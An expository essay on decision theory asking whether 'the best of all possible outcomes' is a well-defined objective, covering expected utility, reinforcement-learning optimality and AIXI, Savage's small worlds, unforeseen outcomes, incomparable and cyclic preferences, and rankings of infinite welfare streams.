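# Whether a global optimum over all possible outcomes is a well-defined objective for agents

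## What optimising over every possible outcome means

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. An agent in this sense is anything that can deliberate and act. Usually that means a person, though the same mathematics covers firms and computer programs. A common short description of an agent is that it aims for the best of all possible outcomes. The technical name for such a target is a global optimum: something at least as good as every other member of the whole set under consideration. (A local optimum only has to beat its near neighbours.)

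It is not obvious that that description picks out a definite target, partly because people use the word "optimum" for four different things: the best outcome in the whole set, the option with the highest expected utility, a policy that does as well as possible after every course of events, and the best option that an agent with limited means will actually find. A proof that one of these exists may show nothing about the other three.

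### Outcomes, options and utility

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. Thoma's *Decision Theory* cites a test for this from the philosopher James Joyce. A description is incomplete if some further circumstance would make the agent like the outcome more or less. For example, "a year on a boat" is incomplete for anyone who also cares whether the money will last the year.

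An option is anything the agent can choose, whether a single act, a plan or a general rule of conduct. Options differ from outcomes because the agent controls only part of what happens, and the rest depends on the state of the world. A walker can choose to leave the umbrella at home, but whether they get wet also depends on the rain.

A preference ordering ranks things from worst to best, and a utility function represents the ranking by giving better things higher numbers. Ordinal utilities show only the order, while cardinal utilities also measure how far apart two things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates a way of measuring those distances that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The method finds the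 chance of Cardiff that would make them indifferent between a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is three in four, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so its utility is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both scales are equally correct, so a single utility number has meaning only relative to the others on its scale.

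### The best outcome and the best option

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight. In symbols, for an option X,

EU(X) = Σ P_X(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P_X(o) is the probability of o if the agent chooses X. Orthodox decision theory tells the agent to prefer the option for which this number is highest.

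Suppose an agent has two options. Option A gives utility 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0, while option B gives 50 for certain. A offers the best possible outcome, but its expected utility is only 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, compared with 50 for B, so the optimal choice is B. The agent can choose A but not which outcome follows, and 99% of the time that outcome is worth 0. A would be the better choice if the prize were worth more than 5,000, or if the chance of getting it were above one half.

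The umbrella problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the same structure with less extreme numbers. The chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella gives utility 5 in any weather, while leaving it gives 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. The best outcome, walking dry with free hands, is possible only without the umbrella, but taking it has the higher expected utility, 5 compared with 4. In other cases, the option with the best possible outcome also has the highest expected utility. In Thoma's own example, a year on a boat is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, with even chances, and staying at home is worth 100. The year on the boat has an expected utility of 110, so it is the better option by both measures.

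A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the best option, as a second version of the umbrella problem shows. The order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the distances between them change, so that being wet is worth 2, being dry with the umbrella 4, and being dry without it 8. Leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. Dovetail's *Values*, a page by a research group in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they work), makes the general point with a fork in the road, where going left changes nothing and going right leads to something either good or bad. An agent that knows only the order of those three results has no basis for choosing.

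An agent chooses among options, so maximising over outcomes is not standard decision theory. The two coincide if the agent is certain what each option leads to, and even then it can reach only the outcomes that some option produces. When the best outcome is itself the target, it tends to be used as an outside measure of success. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* considers calling a process ideal if it carries the world to the top of a preference ordering, then lists rival versions in which the process might also have to start from the bottom or make the climb in the shortest possible time. These definitions grade what a process has achieved, but they do not help an agent decide whether to take a gamble.

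Replacing the best outcome with the highest expected utility makes the target more usable but leaves two questions open. The first is what P_X(o) means. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats P_X(o) as an ordinary conditional probability. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so that option has the higher expected utility. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can affect, and the choice can't affect what is already in the closed box. Taking both boxes then has the higher expected utility, however likely the agent thinks the million is. The two theories therefore give different optima for the same outcomes,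 utilities and beliefs.

The other open question is whether a best option exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. This theorem is a large part of the case for expected utility, but it only guarantees a ranking, and when infinitely many options are available, the ranking may have no best option.

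### Policies and the optimal value

Most agents choose more than once and learn something in between. The standard model for this comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. A history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, and the environment is whatever determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or an automatic check on whether it has reached its goal.

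The value of a policy π after a history h, V^π(h), is the expected total of the rewards still to come. It has to be an expectation for the reason the A/B example gives. As *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, explains, in a noisy environment an agent cannot maximise the total itself. The optimal value is then

V*(h) = sup over policies π of V^π(h).

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this form. It defines a policy as optimal if V^π(h) = V*(h) for every history h. This is strict because it includes histories that the policy would never bring about. A chess player with an optimal policy must know the best reply even in positions that only their own blunder could produce.

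The sum of infinitely many rewards may not be finite. A policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns one half at every step both add up to infinity, so their totals don't show which is better. The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight so that the weights add up to a finite number. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, and the two policies are worth 10 and 5. The first 44 steps carry 99% of the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* introduces discounting explicitly to get around a technical problem, but discounting also changes which outcomes count as better. With these weights, a reward of 1 now beats a reward of 2 ten steps later, whereas an agent that did not care about timing would prefer the reward of 2.

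The "sup" in the formula stands for supremum, the smallest number that no option's value exceeds. It is a maximum only if some option reaches it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example where none does. An agent without discounting may press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. The possible rewards are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so the supremum, V*, is 1. But no optimal policy exists, because waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, and never pressing earns nothing. If a reward at each step counts for 0.9 as much as it would at the step before, the best time to press is step 4, which suggests how much the answer can depend on the discount.

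A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value falls short of the supremum by less than a small chosen amount, epsilon. In the undiscounted button problem, pressing at step 101 is epsilon-optimal for an epsilon of 0.01. A policy that attains the optimal value at the start remains optimal after every history it can reach, but according to Leike's thesis, the same does not hold for epsilon-optimal policies. With the discount weights above, an agent could act perfectly for 44 steps and then earn nothing for ever. Measured from the start, it would lose at most 1% of the available weight, but from step 45 it may be as bad as a policy can be. Anyone who claims epsilon-optimality therefore has to specify whether it holds from the first step or after every history.

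An optimum is easiest to define in a Markov decision process, an environment in which the latest observation, known as the state, and the next action together fix the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of earlier history. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, work with finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a constant discount factor. Under those conditions at least one policy attains the highest value from every state at once, so the agent never has to give up value in one state to gain it in another. A simple procedure approaches the optimal values. It starts from any guess about how much each action is worth in each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the immediate reward plus the discounted average, over the possible next states, of the best guess there. With a discount factor of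 0.9, every round cuts the largest error by at least a tenth, so a guess that is off by 10 comes within 0.01 after 66 rounds. The third kind of optimum, the policy that is best after every history, is therefore well defined here. Chi and colleagues still aim only for the learner to come within epsilon of the optimal value, because it has to estimate the probabilities from samples of how the environment behaves.

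All of that assumes one known environment. An agent that does not know which environment it faces needs a prior, which assigns a weight to each candidate. A universal prior gives every computable environment some positive weight, with a total of at most 1. The conventional weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1024 of the weight. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, maximises expected reward under such a prior. Its policy generally gets less reward in a given environment than the best policy for that environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely, one gives a reward of 1 only for going left, the other gives 1 only for going right, and the agent can go only once. The best policy for the mixture has an expected reward of one half, whereas an agent that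 knew its environment could get 1.

### The attainable optimum

The discussion so far leaves out the work of finding the optimum. Suppose the A/B example had a third option, a safe that yields 80 for certain to anyone who enters the right combination. The agent is physically able to dial the combination, but would need several lifetimes to work it out. The best outcome is still the 100 under A, and dialling the right combination has the highest expected utility of anything the agent could physically do. A sensible agent would still take B, because it can't work out the combination in time.

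Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, calls this last target the "attainable optimum". *Attainable optimum*, his entry last updated in 2017, defines it as the agent's most preferred option among those it can both obtain with its bounded material capabilities and find with its limited cognitive resources. He contrasts it with the theoretical global maximum of the utility function, and adds that the attainable optimum is what running the agent produces in practice. He restricts this to agents that do not optimise "mildly". An agent that satisfices, stopping at the first option that meets a set standard, may stop well short of the attainable optimum.

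This is probably the most useful of the four senses for predicting what an agent will do, but it is also the hardest to state exactly. What an agent can find depends on how long it searches and in what order, and the definition doesn't specify either. A limit on resources also doesn't guarantee that a best option exists. Dovetail points out that there may be no computable agent that comes closest to an uncomputable ideal, just as there is no greatest rational number below pi.

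The theoretical optimum can be useful even if agents miss it. Thoma separates using expected utility theory to guide a choice from using it to judge afterwards whether the choice was rational. If most agents calculate badly and do better with rules of thumb, the theory could be a bad guide but still a good standard for judging their choices. But a standard has to exist before anyone can measure an agent against it.

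### What the objective needs

Stated in full, the instruction to choose what is best over every possible outcome needs all of the following:

- A list of outcomes, detailed enough to include everything the agent cares about, and a list of the options that lead to them.
- A ranking of those outcomes without gaps or cycles. Wherever the agent faces uncertainty it also needs the distances between them.
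- An option that reaches the supremum. A finite set of options with a complete and consistent ranking always contains one.
- An expectation that converges. If utilities have no upper limit, the sum in the formula may be infinite or have no definite value at all.
- Weights over possible environments, for an agent that does not know which one it is in. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike deliberately leaves open how to balance more reward in some environments against less in others, and calls the question of what counts as optimal there notoriously difficult.
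- A boundary between agent and world. The model above treats the agent as separate from its environment, with actions going out and observations coming in. That is accurate for a program that plays chess. It is often false of real agents, which are physical parts of the world they act on.
- A way to compute the answer, or to get near it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) contains a proof that finding an epsilon-optimal policy is no harder than computing the optimal value: estimate the value of each action to within half of epsilon, then take the action with the highest estimate. How hard the optimal value is to compute depends on the environment.

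## Listing and ranking every possible outcome

To aim for the best of all possible outcomes, an agent needs a complete list of outcomes and a ranking of them. A person can produce both by hand for a simple game like noughts and crosses. For most decisions, the list usually leaves something out. Even if the list is complete, there may be no complete ranking of it, or only one that nobody could write down.

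### Small worlds and the grand world

The standard way to list every possible outcome goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage (1972) defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An outcome is anything that may happen to the person, and an option assigns one outcome to each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

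| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage calls this a small world. It has only two states, but they can always be divided further. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage splits each state in two according to the answer. Drechsler's *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (2012) takes a further refinement from Glenn Shafer, in which a guest can taste whether an egg is less than 36 hours old, so "good" divides into "good and fresh" and "good and stale". Each state of a small world is therefore a set of states of a larger one. For example, a dozen eggs, each rotten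 or not, have 4,096 possible states, and "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 of them.

Someone who keeps adding detail ends up with what Savage calls the grand world, whose largest version is the entire past, present and future history of the universe. He admits that a larger world does no harm in principle, and that adopting this one once and for all is therefore tempting. His most serious objection is that its description is vague, and that making it precise would probably stop it from covering everything. This is a problem for any global optimum, because "at least as good as every other outcome" has no definite meaning until the set of outcomes is defined.

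Savage's other objection is to the amount of work. He contrasts two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first to its limit would mean considering every possible policy for the rest of your life, in every detail and against every possible state of the world, and picking one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is beyond anything a human being can do, not because the person might later regret the choice. He thinks this is already true of planning a picnic or playing chess. His solution is to limit attention to a world small enough for the first proverb to be practical. He could not state general rules for choosing that small world, and thought it was probably a matter of judgment and experience.

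The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads these remarks as describing a limit on the whole theory. On his reading, Savage's axioms only require a person's judgments to be consistent with one another. To make them consistent, the person makes snap judgments about what they would believe after each piece of news they might receive, then revises them until none conflict. Savage did something similar after a meeting with the economist Maurice Allais, when he learned that his answers to some choices between gambles broke his own axioms. The process can finish only if the person can go through all the possible news in advance, which nobody can do in science. Newton, for example, could not have been expected to prepare for the discovery that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add up. Binmore argues that after news of that kind, a rational person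 may change their mind in ways that Bayes' rule, the usual formula for updating probabilities on evidence, does not cover.

Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds* and elsewhere, quotes Savage as calling it "preposterous" to use his theory outside a small world. Savage's original wording is slightly milder. He calls the "Look before you leap" principle preposterous "if carried to extremes", and in the same sentence defends it as the right subject for his book. Binmore and Savage agree that nobody can apply the theory to everything at once. But Savage still needed the grand world as a standard to explain when a small world is good enough, though he says he used it tongue in cheek.

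Savage imagines a man called Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. The convertible is worth more to Jones if he gets the holiday he hopes for somewhere warm, so what the small world treats as a certain outcome is really a gamble in a larger one, the grand world. This can distort the probabilities inferred from his bets. Suppose Jones gives the holiday a probability of 50%, and the convertible is worth 3 to him with the holiday and 1 without it. With the convertible as the prize, a bet on the holiday is worth 1.5 to him and a bet against it 0.5. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from those bets would wrongly conclude that he gives the holiday a probability of 75%, even though the bets are perfectly consistent. Savage thought the danger was remote, but he found no general way to check for it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Drechsler reports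 that Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and pointed out that nobody can verify that a small world matches it.

### Outcomes that no model foresaw

Savage's small worlds leave out detail that the agent could have put in. An agent can also lack the idea of an outcome altogether. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, illustrates this with Odysseus and the Sirens. A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events that branches towards the possible outcomes, and Hammond draws four of them for the same voyage:

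1. Naive sailors think they can pass near the Sirens' island and get home early, or avoid it and get home late. Passing near is better.
2. The sorceress Circe warns that sailors who hear the Sirens stay on the island and die. Now avoiding it is better.
3. She adds that the crew could block their ears with wax. Passing near is better again.
4. She adds that Odysseus could leave his own ears open and have himself tied to the mast. He can then hear the song and still get home early.

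Each decision tree has a best option, which changes with each new tree. In ordinary learning, evidence shifts probability among possibilities the agent has already listed. Here the list grows, which Hammond calls enlivening the tree.

According to Hammond, economists' models of agents who are unaware of some possibilities typically rely on a single state space containing every state the agent might ever consider. The theorist knows this whole space, but the agent doesn't. Hammond finds it unreasonable to assume such an all-knowing theorist even for chess. In his own account, the list of possibilities can grow in ways that no one has described beforehand, and new possibilities can lead to further ones. The agent may know that it is missing something, but it can't write down the complete space.

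Hammond concedes that this leaves him a narrow subject. If the agent fully models a possible surprise, the result is an ordinary tree. If the agent doesn't model it at all, as with the naive sailors, a theory has nothing to analyze. He is interested in the case in between, where the agent expects its model to need revision but can only partly describe that revision.

His method is to cut the tree wherever a branch is too complicated or too obscure to follow. The agent replaces the branch with a single number, a "subjective evaluation", which is its estimate of what the branch would have been worth after a full analysis. It then works backwards from the end, as it would in a complete finite tree. The value of a chance event is the average of the values that follow, weighted by their probabilities, and the value of a choice is the highest value among its branches.

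In one of Hammond's examples, an agency is considering deepening a village well when it realises that this could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving the well alone is worth 0, and that deepening it has a 70% chance of going smoothly, which is worth 10, and a 30% chance of causing trouble with the neighbours, which the agency can't analyse. If the agency values that trouble at −20, deepening is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so it should dig. If it values the trouble at −25, deepening is worth −0.5, so it should not.

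Chess programs have long used numbers of this kind. In one method, Monte Carlo tree search, the program estimates a position's value by playing out many partly random continuations. These estimates can be checked because the rules of chess fix every possible game, and published tables already give perfect play for positions with seven pieces or fewer. No such tables exist for the well. Hammond accepts that a fully rational agent would have to justify its evaluations, and that his theory doesn't justify them, just as Savage's theory doesn't justify a person's probabilities.

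After each decision, the agent also has to revise its model, dropping the branches it can no longer reach and using the effort saved to add detail to the rest. Hammond thinks a failure to do this may explain why Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in a game against the program Deep Fritz. Kramnik had planned the losing move five moves earlier and, by his own account, had rechecked the line repeatedly since then. In Hammond's interpretation, he was still checking an old model of the game.

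A finite tree that the agent has cut in this way always has a best choice, so Hammond keeps maximisation. But that choice is best only relative to one tree and to the agent's guesses about what lies beyond the cuts, which is a much weaker standard than a global optimum.

### Whether a catch-all state is enough

A Bayesian, someone who holds that rational agents maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, can reply that none of this is really new. If the description is too coarse, the agent can make it finer, as Savage did with the rotten egg. If the agent suspects that it has missed something, it can add a state, "something else happens", and give it a probability, so that the states cover everything by definition.

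Finer states help when the agent can put its doubt into words. The cook can ask whether a rotten egg spoils an omelette, and so can split the states by the answer. Drechsler calls this the reduction argument and holds that it doesn't always work. It seems to fail for the naive sailors, who couldn't divide their states by whether there were Sirens because nobody had told them about Sirens.

The catch-all state covers that gap, but the agent also needs to know what each option is worth in that state. Suppose the sailors value getting home early at 10 and getting home late at 8, and they allow a 5% chance that something else happens near the island. Passing near is then worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × v, where v is the value of "something else". This is more than 8 only if v is above −30. The sailors' list of outcomes doesn't help them decide whether it is, so they have to supply the number themselves,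 as Hammond's agent does at a cut. The Bayesian is right that the formula still applies, but it no longer runs over a list of possible outcomes.

A catch-all state also adds no options. The best plan in the fourth tree, which uses wax and rope, does not appear in the first tree, whatever the value of v.

The agent must also decide how to revise its probabilities when it finds out what "something else" was. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, that keeps the relative probabilities of the old states unchanged. Under this rule, a sailor who thought fair winds four times as likely as a storm should still think so after hearing about the Sirens. Hammond adopts the rule for his trees, while Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticised it. The rule seems wrong when the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. For example, a sailor who learns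 that a sea god bears the crew a grudge should probably expect more storms. Hammond treats Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples as a sign of how limited the revisions in his model are.

The full list could exist even if nobody can write it down, which is plausible for chess. If the same were true of life in general, the best outcome might serve as a standard for judging choices afterwards, but no agent could use it to choose. Savage's worry that the list is too vague to define would also remain.

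### Gaps and cycles in the ranking

Even if the list is complete, the ranking can fail in two ways. There may be two outcomes where neither is better, yet they are not equally good. The ranking may also be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. The artist's life offers creative freedom, and the banker's offers security and travel. Neither seems better for her overall. They don't seem exactly equal either, because then an extra $1,000 in salary would make the artist's life better than the banker's, and it doesn't seem to. Philosophers call such lives incomparable.

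Suppose Patricia has three options: artist, artist with the extra $1,000, and banker. The first is worse than the second, so she can rule it out. No option is better than either of the other two, but neither of them is at least as good as the other. The economist Amartya Sen calls an option maximal if no other option is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other option. Patricia therefore has two maximal options and no optimal one. She can take either of the two if she only needs to avoid choosing something worse than she could have had, but she has no global optimum to choose.

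Cycles are worse. Suppose someone compares three flats on rent, size and location, and prefers whichever flat wins on two of the three.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Flat X | Flat Y | Flat Z |
| Size | Flat Y | Flat Z | Flat X |
| Location | Flat Z | Flat X | Flat Y |

X beats Y on rent and location, Y beats Z on rent and size, and Z beats X on size and location. Every flat loses to another, so there is not even a maximal option. With finitely many options, only a cycle can cause this. If there are no cycles, a search that starts at any option and keeps moving to a better one can never return to an option it has left, so it must stop at a maximal option.

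Most decision theorists regard cyclic preferences as a mistake, but they disagree about gaps. In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness, the assumption that a ranking has no gaps, "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought that completeness, like other axioms, describes people inaccurately, but he also doubted that rationality requires it.

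One objection to gaps is that they seem to let an agent trade its way to a worse outcome. Patricia, who has the artist's job with the extra $1,000, may swap it for the banker's job, since that is not worse. She may then swap the banker's job for the artist's job without the extra money, for the same reason. She has now lost $1,000 in two swaps that each looked permissible. She can prevent this by refusing anything worse than what she has already turned down, but then her choice depends on her past as well as her current options.

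Tarsney and colleagues raise a different objection, which involves chance. Suppose that a coin toss will decide the careers of two people, Ann and Bob, and that the artist's and banker's lives are incomparable for both of them.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Bob a banker | Ann is a banker, Bob an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are artists, each with an extra $1,000 | Both are bankers |

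Lottery 1 gives Ann and Bob each an even chance of the two lives. Lottery 2 does the same, except that the artist's life comes with more money. Lottery 2 is therefore better for Ann and better for Bob, and it seems to follow, by a principle called Personal Good, that it is better overall. But if the two lives are incomparable, both possible results of Lottery 2 are also incomparable with both possible results of Lottery 1. A second principle, Negative Dominance, holds that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's, so Lottery 2 is not better. Anyone who accepts both principles, along with some modest background assumptions, has to give up the idea that the two lives are incomparable. The paper extends the argument to incomparability between whole populations, such as a larger population and a happier one.

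They also list ways to resist the argument. An egalitarian who cares about how equal people's lives turn out may already reject Personal Good. It also seems odd for rules about lotteries to settle whether an artist's life is better than a banker's, since that question looks more basic. But they think a defender of gaps would most naturally reject Negative Dominance.

Lederman's one-person example shows why this might be reasonable. A consumer wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. They neither prefer nor disprefer trading two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. If a coin toss decides which trade they get, they gain one apple and one orange on average, which they would certainly like.

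Suppose the gap exists because several exchange rates are all reasonable. Let an apple be worth w and an orange 1 − w, with w anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. At w = 0.2, the first trade is worth −0.8 and the second 2.8. At w = 0.8, the first is worth 2.8 and the second −0.8, so neither trade is better than nothing at every rate. The coin toss is worth exactly 1 at every rate. On this view of gaps, it makes sense to accept the toss even though neither of its results is preferable to not trading. Lederman prefers to keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence, the condition that mixing the same third lottery into two others never changes which is better, and he proves that a theory of this kind is consistent. Giving up Independence is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to maximise expected utility, since it is one of the conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

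Ethics also gives reasons to doubt that there is a single ranking. Ethicists have proved several impossibility theorems about populations, in which a few attractive principles contradict each other. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox illustrates the problem. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10. Adding ten more people with lives worth living, at a welfare of 4, doesn't seem to make things worse. Moving everyone to a welfare of 8 then seems better, because the total rises from 140 to 160 and everyone is equal. Yet many people think the original ten were better than twenty people at 8. These judgments form a cycle, and repeating the two changes leads towards a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

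A single objective function can't contain a cycle, so it must violate one of these judgments. For a medical decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, this is a practical reason not to use an objective function in the strict sense. Alternatives include a partial ranking, which leaves the contested comparisons open, and a probability distribution over several complete rankings. For both, the impossibility theorems imply a minimum level of uncertainty in the objective. A partial ranking may have no best option, only maximal ones, meaning options that no other option beats. A distribution over rankings gives a best option only if there is some way to combine them, and averaging requires a common scale for comparing gains under one ranking with losses under another.

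### Infinite streams of welfare

The gaps in the ranking so far come from disagreement about values, but when outcomes go on forever, gaps appear even if everyone agrees that more welfare is better and that all people count equally.

Write an outcome as an endless list of numbers, one for the welfare of each generation. Compare (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Both totals are infinite, so adding up does not help. Discounting would favour the first stream, because its first 1 comes earlier. But many people think that a generation's date of birth should not affect how much it counts. Economists express this idea as a condition called Anonymity, which discounting breaks, and pair it with a condition called Pareto, which discounting meets:

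- Pareto: if no generation is worse off in one stream than in another, and at least one is better off, then the first stream is better.
- Anonymity: if two streams differ only in that finitely many generations have swapped places, they are equally good.

Anonymity has to be limited to reshuffles of finitely many generations. Changing the second number in (1, 0, 1, 0, …) from 0 to 1 makes the stream better by Pareto. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so an infinite reshuffle turns one into the other. If anonymity covered such reshuffles, the two streams would have to be equally good, which contradicts Pareto.

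Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that, with the finite version, some complete and transitive ranking of all such streams meets both conditions. The proof starts with only the comparisons that the conditions require. Stream x counts as at least as good as stream y if some finite reshuffle of x is at least as high as y in every place.

This partial ranking never makes y at least as good as x when x is better by Pareto. For any reshuffle of y, some finite block of generations contains everyone the reshuffle moves and someone who is better off in x. The reshuffle leaves y's total over the block unchanged, and x's total there is higher, so someone in the block must be worse off in the reshuffled y than in x. The partial ranking is therefore consistent, and by a general theorem, any consistent partial ranking can be extended to a complete one without reversing any of its comparisons.

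That last step uses the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them. A complete ranking has to say whether (1, 0, 1, 0, …), where the odd generations do better, is better than, worse than or as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, …), where the even ones do. Pareto and Anonymity leave this open, and the proof settles it and infinitely many similar cases without giving any method.

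William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 proved that no complete ranking that meets both conditions can have an explicit description. Lauwers showed that any such ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set, an object that mathematicians can't prove to exist without some form of the axiom of choice. Tarsney and colleagues describe the choice as between a ranking with gaps and a ranking with no finite description, which no finite agent could represent, let alone know. So a complete ranking exists, but it can't guide anyone. Nor can a utility function represent it, because Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no assignment of real numbers to the streams satisfies both conditions.

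This is awkward for Tarsney and colleagues, because their argument against gaps also applies to infinite streams. They offer the results of Zame and Lauwers as one reason to resist that argument. Another is that their two principles conflict even without gaps if there is no limit on how many people might exist. In their example, the first person is certain to exist. Two more people exist unless the first of a list of possible states occurs, four more exist unless one of the first two occurs, and so on. In each state, the newest group has a welfare of −1 and everyone else who exists has +1. The probabilities of the states give each person, if they exist, a two-thirds chance of +1. Yet total welfare is −1 in every state (1 − 2 in the second, 1 + 2 − 4 in the third). Reversing all the signs gives each person only a one-third chance of +1 but makes the total +1 for certain. The first lottery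 is better by Personal Good, but if outcomes are judged by total welfare, all of its outcomes are worse than any outcome of the second.

Partial rankings don't compare every pair of outcomes, but they can still settle many comparisons. Economists use one called overtaking, which ranks one stream above another if, from some date on, its running total stays ahead. A steady 1 per generation overtakes a steady one half, without any discounting. It also overtakes a stream that starts with 10 and then gives one half forever. The steady stream of ones is 9 behind after the first generation, draws level after the nineteenth and stays ahead from then on. A discount factor of 0.9 would reverse this ranking, since the steady stream would be worth 10 and the other stream 14.5.

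Overtaking doesn't rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because their running totals are equal at every other step. A weaker version ranks one stream above another if, after some date, its total is never lower and is higher infinitely often. This version ranks the first stream above the second. Neither version can rank a constant stream of 1s against one that repeats 2, 0, 0, 2 forever, because each total repeatedly exceeds the other.

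How much a gap in the ranking matters depends on where it is. If the options are a steady 1, a steady one half, and 10 followed by one half for ever, the steady 1 overtakes both others and is optimal, even though the ranking has gaps elsewhere. If the options also include the stream that repeats 2, 0, 0, 2, neither that stream nor the steady 1 overtakes the other, so both are maximal and there is no optimum.

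## When a best policy exists and when it does not

Suppose the agent does have a full list of outcomes and a utility function that ranks them. A best option must exist if there are finitely many options, but may not exist if there are infinitely many. The main tool for the infinite case is the extreme value theorem: if the set of options is compact and the function that gives each option its value is continuous, some option reaches the maximum value.

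A set is compact if every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The numbers from 0 to 1 are compact if both ends are included. Without the 1, the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, ... converges to a number outside the set, and the set has no largest number. A function is continuous if, whenever a sequence of options converges to a limit, their values converge to the limit's value. Suppose each number from 0 to 1 has a value equal to itself, except that 1 has value 0. The set is compact, but no number is best, because the values rise toward 1 as the numbers approach 1, then drop to 0 at 1 itself.

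The proof starts with a sequence of options whose values are within 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on of the supremum. By compactness, some subsequence converges to an option in the set, and by continuity that option's value is the supremum. Compactness and continuity are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if an agent can name any positive whole number n and gets 1/n, its best choice is 1, even though its set of options isn't compact.

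### Policies over endless histories

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) applies the theorem to policies. It defines the distance between two policies that first differ at step t as e^(−t), so policies that act alike for longer are closer.

Compactness then follows from having finitely many actions and finitely many percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. With two actions and two percepts, the agent could face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories in the first three steps, so there are 2^21, or about two million, ways to assign actions to them. In any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many must therefore agree on step 1, infinitely many of those must also agree on step 2, and so on. The choices they agree on define a policy, and a subsequence converges to it. If there were infinitely many actions, each policy in the sequence could start with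 a different one, and the argument would fail at step 1.

Continuity comes from bounded rewards and summable discounting, which means the discount weights have a finite sum. Two policies that agree for t steps can differ only in their rewards after that. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the maximum value is 10, and policies that agree for 100 steps differ in value by less than 0.0003. Unbounded rewards can grow faster than the weights shrink. If pressing a button at step t gave a reward of 2^t, and the weight were 0.9^t, the discounted reward would be 1.8^t, which grows without limit.

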